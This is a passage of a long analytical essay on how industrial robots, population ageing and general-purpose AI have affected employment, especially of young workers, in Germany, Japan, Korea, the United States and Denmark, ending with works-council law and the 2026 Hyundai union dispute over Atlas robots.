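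Within the United States, where regions share most labour laws, faster-ageing commuting zones were more likely to have a firm that installs and maintains robots. The link is weak in a simple comparison and becomes clear only when Acemoglu and Restrepo use past birth rates to predict ageing. As more direct evidence that labour scarcity leads to mechanisation, they cite research showing that American farms bought mechanical harvesters after the government stopped admitting temporary Mexican workers.

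### When the workforces shrank

The approximate figures below come from national statistics and count people aged 15 to 64.

| Working-age population, millions | 1995 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 56 | 53 |
| Japan | 87 | 74 |
| South Korea | 32 | 36 |

Official projections put Japan's working-age population at about 45 million in 2070. Korea's working population will fall by 35% by 2050, according to an estimate in a Parliament of Australia research paper. Germany's statistics office projected in 2022 that the number of people aged 20 to 66 would fall by 1.6 to 4.8 million by the mid-2030s, depending on immigration.

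The timing does not fit a simple shortage of people. Japan installed robots fastest in the 1980s, when its working-age population grew by about 7 million. Korea's grew until around 2019, by which time the country already led the world in robot density. Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation fits the timing better, because it depends on the balance between older and younger workers and on what firms expect. A boom can also make workers scarce while the population is still growing, as it did in Japan in the 1980s.

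Ageing matters more for what happened to workers afterwards. Japanese factories have lost about 4.5 million jobs since the mid-1990s, while the country's working-age population has fallen by 13 million. Germany had about 1.36 million births in 1964 and only about 780,000 in 1975. Those born in 1975 turned 19 in 1994, the first year of the German robot data. When car plants began to hire fewer entrants, far fewer young people were looking for a first job than ten years earlier.

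### How much automation retirement can absorb

Suppose a company has 1,000 workers, its output stays the same, and 3% of its staff retire each year. It can automate none of its work, 2% of it a year or 6% a year. After ten years the results are:

| | No automation | 2% a year | 6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining staff | 1,000 | 817 | 539 |
| Retired | 300 | 274 | 231 |
| Hired | 300 | 91 | 0 |
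| Dismissed | 0 | 0 | 231 |

At 2% a year nobody loses a job, but about 70% of the openings disappear. At 6% the company hires nobody for ten years and still has to dismiss 231 people. It could avoid the dismissals only if sales grew by a little over 3% a year. The example also assumes the company can move people freely between jobs. If the robots weld and the people retiring are clerks, it has to retrain welders for office work.

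Whether the missing openings harm anyone depends on how many people wanted them. In the first year of 2% automation, 30 people retire, robots take over 20 jobs and the company hires 10 people. If 30 suitable people apply, 20 of them have to look elsewhere. If only 10 apply, the other 20 jobs would have stayed empty even without the robots, so the robots harm nobody. The company's employment records look the same in both cases, so we can't conclude from a lack of dismissals that robots only filled gaps.

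Dauth and colleagues' early estimate was that robots removed about 0.2% of German manufacturing jobs each year. Retirement could easily absorb losses of that size, though the pace was probably much faster in some car plants.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japanese nursing homes show what happens when robots enter a sector that is short of workers. Nursing home care isn't traded internationally, and the government sets its price, so neither foreign customers nor lower prices can explain any job gains. Care work is badly paid and hard on the back, and it has about twice as many vacancies per applicant as the average Japanese job. The government expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040.

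Most of the machines, which are not industrial robots, are sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls. Others help staff lift residents, help residents move or bathe, or keep them company. In 2017, 26% of the nursing homes in a national survey used at least one of the machines.

Two studies by overlapping groups of researchers have examined their effects. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024; journal version 2025) uses surveys of homes from 2020 and 2022. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues; journal version August 2026) uses the 2017 survey.

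| | Lee and colleagues | Eggleston and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Homes with more and fewer robots | Homes with and without robots, using subsidies as an instrument |
| Care workers | 3% more when monitoring robots double | 28% more |
| Type of contract | Mostly non-regular | Only non-regular |
| Staff leaving | Lower quit rates | Fewer managers report problems keeping staff, but no significant change in turnover |
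| Quality of care | Fewer restraints and bedsores, but more falls with mobility robots | Not measured |

The first study can show only a correlation between robots and staffing. Good management may explain why some homes buy robots, keep their staff and prevent bedsores. The estimated 3% staffing gain is modest, at about 1.2 extra care workers or nurses per home, according to a summary by Lee and colleagues for the Cato Institute.

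From 2015, some prefectures subsidised care robots, typically covering half the price up to 100,000 yen (about 1,000 dollars). To try to isolate cause and effect, Eggleston and colleagues used the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise per home as their instrument. According to Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, this let them "confidently isolate" the effect of the robots.

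Local governments drew up these plans after asking nursing homes whether they wanted robots, so the plans partly reflect the homes' own intentions. If homes that were about to expand asked for more robots, using the plans as an instrument would wrongly attribute the expansion to the robots. The money also came from funds that paid for recruiting care workers, though the study adjusts for this.

The results are also implausibly large. The average home had about 12 non-regular care workers, and Eggleston and colleagues estimate that adopting robots roughly doubled that number. Without the instrument, homes with robots had only about 4% more care workers, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers think the simple comparison is too low because homes that struggle to hire are more likely to buy robots. This may explain part of the gap, but it is hard to believe that bed sensors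 had such a large effect. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* cites a report that about half of the facilities with such equipment do not use it effectively.

Both studies make it unlikely that robots reduced the number of people working in these homes. They provide less evidence about the amount of work or how good the jobs were. Neither the 2017 survey nor the study based on it measures hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two part-timers would appear to have grown. The estimate for regular staff is a small fall that could easily be zero. Lee and colleagues found that homes with more robots wanted more part-time, less experienced staff and fewer experienced ones, according to the Kellogg Institute. Lifting aids may let a new recruit do what only a practised carer could do before, which helps a home that can't find staff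 but makes experience less valuable.

### Did ageing make robots harmless?

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, robots that a country develops because it is ageing never push production workers' wages below where they were before the ageing began. Firms add these robots because wages have risen, so if the robots pushed wages back to where they started, firms would have no reason to add more. Wages can fall, however, in a country that adopts robots because foreign engineers have made them better. This could explain why robots harmed workers more in the United States, which aged more slowly and imports most of its robots.

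But this model also assumes full employment, so it can't show whether robots cause unemployment. Robots in Germany and Japan also improved for reasons other than ageing. Workers may lose in relative terms even if their wages don't fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that, between 1995 and 2007, ten more older people per 100 younger ones were associated with a labour share about three percentage points lower in the same industry.

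The contrast with the United States is weak evidence for the demographic explanation because the United States also exports less than Germany and has weaker unions and dismissal protection. Any of these differences could explain why it lost more jobs per robot, and a comparison of a few countries can't separate them. The age groups affected also differed. American job losses fell mainly on people aged 35 to 54, whereas Germans of that age mostly kept their jobs and new workers found fewer openings. Ageing alone doesn't predict that difference, but hiring and dismissal practices could explain it.

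The German evidence on shortages is mixed. Works councils made little difference to retention where workers were hard to replace, which suggests that scarcity itself protects workers. But Benmelech and Zator found that although firms bought robots when they had trouble hiring, total employment in the exposed industries and regions still fell modestly. A firm that buys a robot during a shortage may still be using it ten years later, when the shortage has ended and welders are looking for work.

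Germany's large generation born around 1964 is now retiring, but this creates openings for young people only if employers fill the vacant jobs. Factories have been shedding jobs, mostly by hiring fewer people.

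## Is AI affecting the same workers as robots did?

When factories shrink by not replacing people who retire, young people have to find their first jobs elsewhere. In Germany, many found them at companies that provide IT and other services to businesses. General-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of cognitive tasks, is now taking over some of that work. It affects different workers than industrial robots did and has spread much faster. Researchers have not found that it reduced total employment in any of the countries discussed here. Young people's employment has fallen in the occupations or industries most exposed to AI in Korea, the United States, Denmark and Germany, but researchers disagree about how much of the fall AI caused.

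### Graduates instead of machine operators

Robots mostly took over the tasks of routine production workers such as welders and machine operators, who were mainly men without degrees. AI models work with text, data and code, so they can do more of the work of accountants, lawyers, programmers and office clerks. *Auswirkungen von KI auf den Arbeitsmarkt* (Stops, 2025) describes ordinary software as suited to simpler tasks and AI as suited to highly skilled work.

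Korean workers' time savings follow the same pattern. In a Bank of Korea study described in Asia Business Daily's *AI Expansion Hits Young People Harder*, AI cut working hours by 7.6% for people with a master's degree, 5.0% for four-year graduates and 0.8% for people with only a high-school education. People with doctorates saved less (3.7%) than people with master's degrees, so exposure does not always rise with education.

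Aum and Shin (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Digital Technologies*, compared Korean regions that were more and less exposed to digital technologies. High-skilled workers and women lost jobs, particularly in services outside IT, whereas robots and the earlier spread of computers had mainly hurt low-skilled men in manufacturing. In IT services, employment of high-skilled workers fell while vacancies for them rose, which suggests that employers wanted newer skills. Their measure of digital technologies covers big data and internet-connected devices as well as AI, so AI alone may not explain these losses.

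### A faster and cheaper technology

A robot costs 20,000 dollars or more, and the firm must also pay to install it. A chatbot subscription costs a few tens of dollars a month, and workers can start using one without their employer's help. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that in late 2024, among Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI, about 40% of those whose employers neither encouraged nor provided chatbots had used one at work. The share was 93% where employers encouraged use and supplied both chatbots and training.

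| | Industrial robots | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed workers | Routine production workers, mostly men | Graduates, programmers and office staff, often women |
| Main users | Large factories | Firms in most industries, with large ones ahead |
| Cost of starting | 20,000 dollars or more | A few tens of dollars a month per user |
| German workplaces using it | 1.55% in 2018 | 24% in 2025 |

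The German AI figure comes from IWH's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). Another 9% of workplaces planned to introduce generative AI, and 67% had no plans to. The same panel survey recorded the much lower robot figure more than forty years after car makers began using robots. Across the OECD, the share of firms using AI of any kind rose from 9% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Egger in the IWH publication. About 52% of large firms used it, but only 17% of small ones.

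In an OECD survey of small and medium-sized firms, 50.8% used generative AI in Germany, 31.3% in Korea and 26.5% in Japan, according to Bang (2026), *AIと韓国労働市場の変化*, a presentation to Korean and Japanese labour researchers. The German figure is twice that of the panel survey, even though small firms would be expected to use AI less than large ones. The OECD survey may have counted employees' own use, or reached firms that were more interested in AI. Japan, the earliest adopter of robots, had the lowest rate of AI use, and the order of the countries is probably more reliable than the percentages.

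About half of the small firms that did not use generative AI said it didn't suit their work. No more than about a fifth thought it was bad value for money, so cost isn't what holds most firms back.

Using a chatbot at work is also different from handing a task over to it. In Denmark, 85% of users put the time they saved into other tasks. Between 8% and 17% of users, depending on how active the employer was, had taken on new tasks such as checking the AI's output, which is a small reinstatement effect.

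### Korea's missing young workers

The most detailed employment figures come from the Bank of Korea, which used National Pension records and the national labour force survey. Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026) reports that the number of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between mid-2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of that decline, or 94%. People in their fifties gained 230,000 jobs over the same period, 173,000 of them in exposed industries.

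The table shows the fall in youth employment since mid-2022 in four knowledge industries. The 2025 figures come from the Bank's earlier study and the 2026 figures from Hong (2026), *AI 시대, 먼저 사라진 청년 일자리*. Korean statistics count software and games publishers under publishing.

| Industry | By July 2025 | By June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information services | −23.8% | −31.4% |
| Publishing | −20.4% | −27.4% |
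| Programming and system integration | −11.2% | −16.6% |
| Professional services, such as law and accounting | −8.8% | −11.6% |

AI models improved greatly between the two studies, but young workers' job losses mostly continued at the same pace. Exposed industries lost 208,000 youth jobs in the first three years, or about 69,000 a year, and another 60,000 in the next eleven months. Of the four industries in the table, only programming lost young workers noticeably faster, at over 5 points in the last year compared with under 4 points a year before that, which is consistent with AI being especially good at writing code.

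The effect also seems to depend on how AI is used. Youth employment fell by 15% in exposed industries where AI can easily replace human judgement and by 9% in those where it mainly assists people. It didn't fall in health care, education or air transport, though AI could in principle do many of the tasks there.

### How much of the fall is demographic?

Korea has fewer young people every year. Its population aged 15 to 29 fell from about 8.6 million in May 2022 to about 8.0 million in May 2025, according to Statistics Korea. At the 2022 employment rate of about 48%, that decline would mean about 300,000 fewer young people in work. Youth employment actually fell by about 420,000 in the labour force survey, so the shrinking population can account for roughly 70% of the fall.

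Population change also weakens another of the Bank's findings. Young people made up 36.9% of new hires in 2014–2019 and 29.3% in 2024–2026. But their share of the population aged 15 and over also fell, from about 21% to about 17%. If their share of new hires had fallen in proportion, it would have dropped to about 30%.

Ageing can't explain why the losses were concentrated in exposed industries, because restaurants and software firms recruit from the same shrinking generation. But the 94% figure overstates this concentration. The exposed industries must make up a large part of the economy, since they also accounted for three quarters of the jobs gained by people in their fifties. They include health care and education, and some of the new workers in their fifties may be hospital carers or cleaners, whose jobs AI hardly affects.

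The labour force survey shows different timing from the pension records. In 2025, manufacturing together with hotels and restaurants made up 67.5% of the fall in youth employment, according to Asia Business Daily's *190,000 Youth Jobs Lost*. Knowledge industries became the main source of the decline only in 2026. In July, 191,362 fewer young people were in work than a year earlier, and 51.3% of the decline was in information and communications and in professional, scientific and technical services. Pension records leave out many people who work short hours, which may be why they show so little of the decline in restaurants. But the survey's estimates for young people in individual industries are imprecise. Youth employment in the two knowledge industries had grown until recently, so part of the drop may be a correction.

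### Weak hiring and worse jobs

Young Korean graduates now have a higher unemployment rate than less educated young people, although the rate has fallen for both groups. According to IANS's *AI exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026), the graduates' rate averaged 8.2% from 2019 to 2022 and 7.0% afterwards, while the rate for less educated young people fell from 8.0% to 5.4%.

Unemployment figures may leave out much of the harm because many young people now settle for worse jobs. In earlier slumps they tended to wait for a regular job, which raised unemployment. Since the pandemic, more of them have taken temporary, daily or part-time work, according to another Bank of Korea study reported in Hong (2026), *AI에 밀리고 경력직에 치이고⋯저임금 일자리 내몰린 청년들*. The number entering regular jobs has fallen by 15% to 20%.

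The Bank gives several reasons for this besides AI. Semiconductors drive Korea's growth but create few regular jobs (Jun, 2026, *Chip-led growth, AI erode youth job quality*). Ordinary weak growth is therefore a poor explanation for Korea, where output is growing in an industry that needs few new workers. Companies also over-hired in digital industries during the pandemic and then cut back, and remote work made it harder for juniors to learn from experienced colleagues.

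Employers began to prefer experienced workers before generative AI, and large companies have been replacing their yearly intake of graduates with hiring for individual vacancies. AI may strengthen this preference by doing the simple research and drafting that once justified hiring a beginner. The two causes are hard to separate because both predict fewer young recruits and more experienced ones, but the preference alone should also affect industries with little exposure to AI. Oh Sam-il, who led the Bank's research, concluded that AI speeds up existing changes in hiring but is not the main cause.

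Each additional year without a job lowers a young person's later real wage by an estimated 6.7%, according to a Bank report described by The Korea Times (2026). Of young people unemployed for one year, 66.1% have a regular job five years later, compared with 56.2% of those unemployed for three years.

Some young workers in Korea also lost jobs they already had. In industries exposed to AI, the number rose from 37,000 in 2016–2019 to 49,000 in the most recent four years. Robots in Germany had no such effect on existing workers. However, some of the Korean job losses may be due to the pandemic hiring boom, since companies that hired too many juniors had more of them to let go.

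Bang's presentation includes a more favourable result, based on employment insurance records from 2018 to 2023. He compared occupations within industries, adjusting for their exposure to robots and software. An occupation ranked ten places higher on a 100-place scale of exposure to generative AI had about 2.5% more pay growth and no significant difference in employment, even among young people. But the data end only a year after ChatGPT appeared, and the exposed occupations were already growing faster before 2018, which Bang warns could hide a loss.

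His estimates for older kinds of AI are closer to the robot findings. Ranking ten places higher in exposure was associated with about 5.5% lower employment, a borderline statistically significant result. The loss was clearest in manufacturing.

### Small effects in Germany, little evidence in Japan

Young Germans in occupations exposed to AI have done only slightly worse than others. *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), compares full-time employment since 2022 in occupations with high and low exposure.

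| Age | Employment growth in exposed occupations, relative to less exposed ones |
|---|---|
| 20–29 | −1.2 points |
| 30–39 | almost +6 points |
| 40–64 | about +5 points |

The gap for people in their twenties is not statistically significant, but it has been growing. The weak economy did more harm, and youth employment in occupations tied to struggling sectors fell by 4.2% between 2022 and 2025. IAB concludes that AI probably played a minor part. According to heise online's *Federal Government*, the German government also attributes the shortage of entry-level IT jobs to the business cycle.

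Higher AI exposure went with falling youth employment in manufacturing and in occupations that don't require a degree. This is unexpected, because these occupations are less exposed on average than graduate ones. The decline could be an early effect of AI on technical drawing, purchasing or office work in factories. But manufacturing also lost the most orders of any sector, and a company short of orders may cut its trainee clerks before its machine operators.

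ifo Institut's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026), published a month later, is more worrying. It compares employment and hiring by age in 140 occupations. In highly exposed occupations, young entrants' employment is falling while total employment remains stable. The two institutes agree on the direction of the change but disagree on its importance. Comparing occupations can't settle that disagreement by itself, because the slump may also have hit some exposed occupations harder than others.

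There is much less evidence for Japan, where no study seems to track young people's employment by AI exposure as the Korean and German studies do. OECD's *Preparing for the impact of AI on job quantity and skills needs* finds no clear sign of job losses and suggests that long-term employment and labour shortages may make them less common than elsewhere. The OECD's survey suggests that low use of AI is also part of the reason.

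*Evidence on Firm Productivity, Organizational Restructuring, and Reallocation in Japan* (Inui, Kim and Kwon, 2026) found that total employment did not fall significantly at firms that developed AI, while the share of high-skilled workers rose. These firms make AI, so this is weak evidence about the accountants and insurers that buy it. *The Impact of AI and Robots on Employment and Wages* (Fukao, Ikeuchi and colleagues, 2025) found that investment in information technology reduced hours and wages in Japan between 2009 and 2019, with smaller losses for young, educated and male workers. If AI follows the Korean pattern, young and educated workers will lose the protection they had from earlier software.

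### Why American and Danish researchers disagree

The largest estimates come from *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses American payroll records from ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. The exposed group is about 19% smaller than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, rather than because they lost more of them. Experienced workers show no gap, and base pay has hardly changed.

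The gap remains after the researchers exclude technology firms and adjust for interest rates and remote work. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of it began before generative AI was widely used. It is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Other American studies add to the doubt. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among new graduates was not significantly higher in June, July and August 2026 than in earlier summers, even counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. But a graduate who takes a job in a café instead of a law firm is not unemployed, so this result and the ADP figures could both be right. Johnston and Makridis, cited by Stanford Digital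 Economy Lab (2026), found that employment grew in exposed sectors up to 2024.

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study comes closest to testing whether AI is the cause, because it identifies which employers use it, while the other studies measure only how exposed an occupation is. It linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. Effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%.

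Danish firms can hire and dismiss people easily, so strict labour law doesn't explain the absence of an effect. Another possibility is that something other than AI reduced entry-level hiring in exposed occupations. The comparison may also understate AI's effect, because many employees use chatbots at workplaces that don't encourage it, and firms may stop hiring juniors because they expect to adopt AI later. Finally, the records end in December 2024, and models have become far more capable since then. The American gap kept widening after that date, but it had already opened, so timing alone can't explain the disagreement.

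Entry-level employment in work exposed to AI has fallen in several countries with different business cycles and population trends, so a purely national explanation is unlikely. AI probably contributes, but it is hard to attribute most of the fall so far to AI, given the Danish result and the large roles of demography in Korea and the weak economy in Germany.

### The jobs that took in entrants

Robots in Germany also hurt entrants more than incumbents, mainly because plants found it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to dismiss someone. Beginners have the same disadvantage with AI, but much of their work also relies on what Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures and which AI models reproduce well. Experienced workers rely more on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and contact with colleagues and clients.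 In the United States, employment of experienced workers has risen in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge.

Job losses from AI may also be building up faster than those from robots did. Korea, with a smaller workforce than Germany, has lost about 71,000 youth jobs a year since 2022. If AI caused only a fifth of that decline, it would be eliminating about as many jobs a year as robots did in Germany, where an early estimate put the loss at roughly 14,000 factory jobs a year.

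Young Germans who didn't start at a car plant more often went to university or found work in business services. Graduate and IT jobs are now among the most exposed to AI, and in Korea young people's employment has fallen most in information services, software and professional services. Young people can't simply turn to factory work instead, because German plants are still cutting jobs and IAB's warning sign concerns manufacturing and occupations that don't require a degree.

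Some entrants may gain from the technology. Danish workers who adopted chatbots were more likely to change occupation, often moving into IT support or office work that requires no formal qualification. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's, though the switchers may have been unusually ambitious to begin with and are too few to affect the average. In Korea, health care and education have so far kept their young workers, and Japanese care homes can't find enough staff. Someone who would otherwise have become a programmer could take one of those jobs, but care work pays badly and makes little use of a computer science degree.

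## Which of these institutions can also work for AI?

German works councils, retraining and dismissal law mostly helped people who already had jobs when the robots arrived. They can probably do the same for many office workers as long as AI replaces only some of the tasks in each job. They do much less for young people looking for a first job, who seem to be losing the most from AI so far. These institutions also worked partly because a robot is a large machine that a company orders on a certain date, whereas AI can reach an office through a software update or an employee's own phone.

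### German councils and AI

Germany amended its Works Constitution Act to cover AI in June 2021. An employer that plans to use AI in its work processes must tell the works council in good time. A council that has to assess an AI system can bring in an expert at the employer's cost without proving that it needs one, though the two sides still have to agree on the person and the fee. The council's right to approve guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals also applies when an AI system helps to write them.

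These additions don't let a council refuse an AI system. Under its strongest right, which dates from 1972, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing any technical system that can record how employees behave or perform. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. The Federal Labour Court applies the rule to any system that could monitor people, whatever the employer intends, and in 2018 it included even attendance records kept in Excel. Most AI tools that store what each employee types therefore need the council's agreement.

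A council can use this right to delay the introduction of a chatbot until the company agrees on who may read the logs. It has no comparable right over staff numbers, so it has to trade its approval for promises about jobs, as with robots.

Two other rights affect employment more directly. If an employer changes people's work so much that their skills no longer suffice, the council can insist on training. If a company with more than 20 employees introduces fundamentally new working methods, the council can force it to agree a "social plan" that compensates workers who lose out. But when a company shrinks by not hiring, the plan compensates nobody, because the people who lose out never worked there.

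The EU's AI Act adds little on this point. It requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that select applicants, evaluate staff or influence promotions and dismissals. A chatbot that drafts letters or summarises contracts usually isn't high-risk, although this is the kind of AI that takes over office tasks. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone it to December 2027.

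### Updates and private accounts

In 2024 the Hamburg labour court ruled on a company that let employees use ChatGPT in their web browsers through private accounts and had published guidelines for its use. The works council asked the court to stop this, and the court refused. The company couldn't monitor employees through the accounts because it couldn't see what they typed, and rules about how to do the work did not need the council's agreement.

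The council would have had a much stronger case if the company had bought licences and could read the logs. An employer that wants to avoid negotiations therefore has a reason to let its staff keep using private accounts, even though this puts company data at greater risk. Employees' use of private accounts for work was already common in Denmark in 2024.

A council can negotiate over updates only if it hears about them. When a supplier adds an AI assistant to office software the company already uses, the council's right applies again if the new function can record more about employees. A council does not have time to check every update, so a sensible agreement lists the permitted functions and keeps new ones switched off until the council has reviewed them. In large companies the local council may have no say. The Federal Labour Court decided in 2022 that Microsoft's Office 365 was a matter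 for the company-wide council, because the company administered the software centrally.

French law also requires consultation. In February 2025 the court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend new AI tools because it had started using them, as a "pilot", before it had finished consulting its works council. The company only had to complete the consultation to resume using them.

In 2025, German film producers agreed with the union ver.di and the actors' union BFFS to get an actor's consent before creating a digital replica. Actors can enforce this easily because anyone can see whose face a replica copies. An accountant has no such claim to tasks that a language model learned from many other accountants.

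Most office workers have no council to negotiate for them. German works councils cover most employees in car and machinery making but far fewer in IT or retail. Japan has no comparable system, and only about one employee in six belongs to a union. Korean workplaces with 30 or more employees must have a labour-management council, which the employer has to consult about new technology but can overrule.

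Where a works council exists, it may do more to protect jobs from AI than it did from many robots. Councils raised retention during automation mainly where employers could easily replace workers, and weak hiring now makes many junior office staff easy to replace. Employers object that negotiations delay tools their competitors already use, and there is less time to negotiate over an AI tool bought by monthly subscription than over a factory line planned years ahead. There seems to be no study yet of whether councils protect jobs when companies introduce AI.

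### Hyundai's union and the Atlas robots

Korea has had the most direct conflict over who decides when AI enters a workplace. Hyundai Motor Group owns the American company Boston Dynamics, which makes a humanoid robot called Atlas. The group presented Atlas at a technology fair in Las Vegas in January 2026 and said it would use the robot at its car plant in the US state of Georgia by 2028, with further expansion by 2030 (Boston Dynamics, 2026). It also plans to build 30,000 robots a year (Axios, *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028*, 2026) and to place more than 25,000 at Hyundai and Kia plants (Herald Business, *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks*).

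Atlas is closer to an industrial robot than to a chatbot. But the company wants Atlas to use AI to do many different tasks, so it could affect far more jobs in a plant than a welding robot does.

The union replied on 22 January that "not a single robot can be deployed at worksites" without its agreement, The Korea Times (2026) reported. The union argued that a company has to keep paying people but not robots. Maintaining an Atlas robot would cost up to 14 million won (9,500 dollars) a year, about a third of the average Hyundai worker's base pay, but this excludes the robot's purchase price. Hyundai said the robots would mainly do repetitive and dangerous work that people avoid.

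The union also accused Hyundai of moving production abroad, because it plans to raise the Georgia plant's capacity from under 100,000 cars a year to more than 500,000 by 2028. The veto the union demands would not apply in Georgia, where Atlas will start, and would give Hyundai one more reason to build cars there. ITIF's *Hyundai Motor’s Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea’s Real AI Challenge* argues that slower adoption doesn't preserve domestic jobs in the long run because it shifts investment to other countries.

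In June, during wage talks that had begun in May, the union demanded that Hyundai not use AI to replace workers. According to Herald Business, Hyundai answered that Korea's privacy law and new AI Basic Act gave enough protection and that it was too early to predict AI's effect on employment. That answer was weak because neither law gives workers a say in whether a machine takes over their tasks. But Hyundai had disclosed no plans to use Atlas in its Korean plants, so it could fairly say that no jobs there were at stake yet.

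On 24 June more than 86% of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) gives 92%, and both figures are correct if the second counts only the members who voted. Partial strikes began on 13 July, at first for two hours per shift.

Money seems to have been the main obstacle to an agreement before the Hyundai Motor strike. *Hyundai Motor begins three-day strike after wage talks fail* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) lists the demands as higher pay and bonuses, a later retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, with AI as a background worry. Edaily reported that by 6 July, a week before the strike, the two sides had also come close to a special accord on AI, electric car plants and batteries. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction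 of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) presents the dispute as a strike against Atlas, which is at best half true.

On 21 August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. By then each shift had stopped for 60 hours, and Hyundai had lost production of about 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won in sales, according to an industry estimate in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal*. Four days later the two sides reached a tentative agreement. The table compares it with the union's demands, drawing mainly on The Korea Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Union Reach Tentative Wage Agreement After 111 Days* (2026).

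| The union's demand | The August agreement |
|---|---|
| No robots without the union's consent | Hyundai shares its progress on new technology, and both sides respond jointly |
| Guaranteed employment under AI | 500 new production workers: 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028 |
| Retirement at 65 instead of 60 | Only if the law changes |
| 149,600 won more base pay a month | 100,000 won more |
| A bonus of 30% of net profit | 400% of monthly base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
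| Reinstatement of dismissed members | Refused |

Hyundai also dropped its attempts to seize 21.17 billion won in damages from the union and its members over earlier actions. Both sides declared that AI and robotics were necessary for the company's future. AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) describes a commitment to discuss employment when the company starts new businesses.

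The members approved the agreement on 31 August. Of the 39,638 members, 31,166 voted, with 19,183 in favour and 11,914 against (Choi, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*). The supporters were 61.55% of voters but only 48% of all members.

### What the agreement protects

Instead of the veto it sought, the union got information and a promise of 500 jobs, which Lee describes in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* as a way to ease fears of job losses.

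The promised hiring is small compared with the number of people leaving. More than 2,000 production workers retire every year, according to *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026). If that continues, at least 4,000 will retire over 2027 and 2028, and the new workers will replace about one in eight of them. Hyundai rehires some retirees on fixed-term contracts, which will slow the decline in the workforce but also leave fewer openings for young people. 권 and 황 conclude that the company gained automation and the union gained jobs. The company gained more, because it can cut several thousand jobs through retirement without breaking the agreement.

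Critics on the left make a similar point. The World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) says the company has cut nearly 10,000 jobs in the past decade and calls the hiring pledge worthless because it lies in the future. That goes too far, since the pledge has a date and a number, so the union can check whether the company keeps it. The promise to "share progress" on robots is much harder to check.

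Raising the retirement age to 65 would help current union members, but probably at the expense of young applicants. Korea raised the retirement age to 60 starting in 2016, and Bank of Korea researchers estimated in 2025 that each additional older employee was associated with 0.4 to 1.5 fewer young employees, mainly in large and unionised firms.

The union did better over Hyundai's plan to demolish and rebuild part of its Ulsan factory from September 2027. Herald Business' *Agreement reached Friday, two days after union secured strike rights on Wednesday* describes a deal that gives the affected workers priority for places at the electric car factory and a right to return after the rebuilding. Pay during the 40-month shutdown remains unsettled, and some members think the terms are worse than Kia's. Still, the workers have a definite right, probably because Hyundai needed the union's cooperation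 by a certain date, and it doesn't yet need that cooperation for Atlas in Korea.

Kia, Hyundai's sister company, reached a similar deal the same day. In its job security accord, both sides agreed to try to make the company more competitive so that jobs become safer, iNews24 (2026) reports. This too is an aim and does not guarantee anyone's job.

Subcontractors' employees had no part in the agreement. The union asked Hyundai to bargain over their conditions, but the company refused because these workers are not a party to its wage talks. Under Korea's "Yellow Envelope" law, which took effect in March 2026, a company may have to bargain with its subcontractors' workers if it effectively controls their working conditions. The law also allows strikes over management decisions that affect working conditions, which might include introducing robots. In June, a regional labour commission was still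 considering whether the law made Hyundai the employer of its subcontractors' staff.

People in the robot industry think that Korean unions are too hostile. Susanne Bieller, general secretary of the International Federation of Robotics, told Korea JoongAng Daily that Germany's strong unions understand the benefits of the technology and support it. Her organisation represents robot makers, but German worker representation has in fact generally not kept robots out. However, German workers have legal rights to consultation and training that apply before any strike, whereas Hyundai's workers have to win such rights in each round of bargaining.

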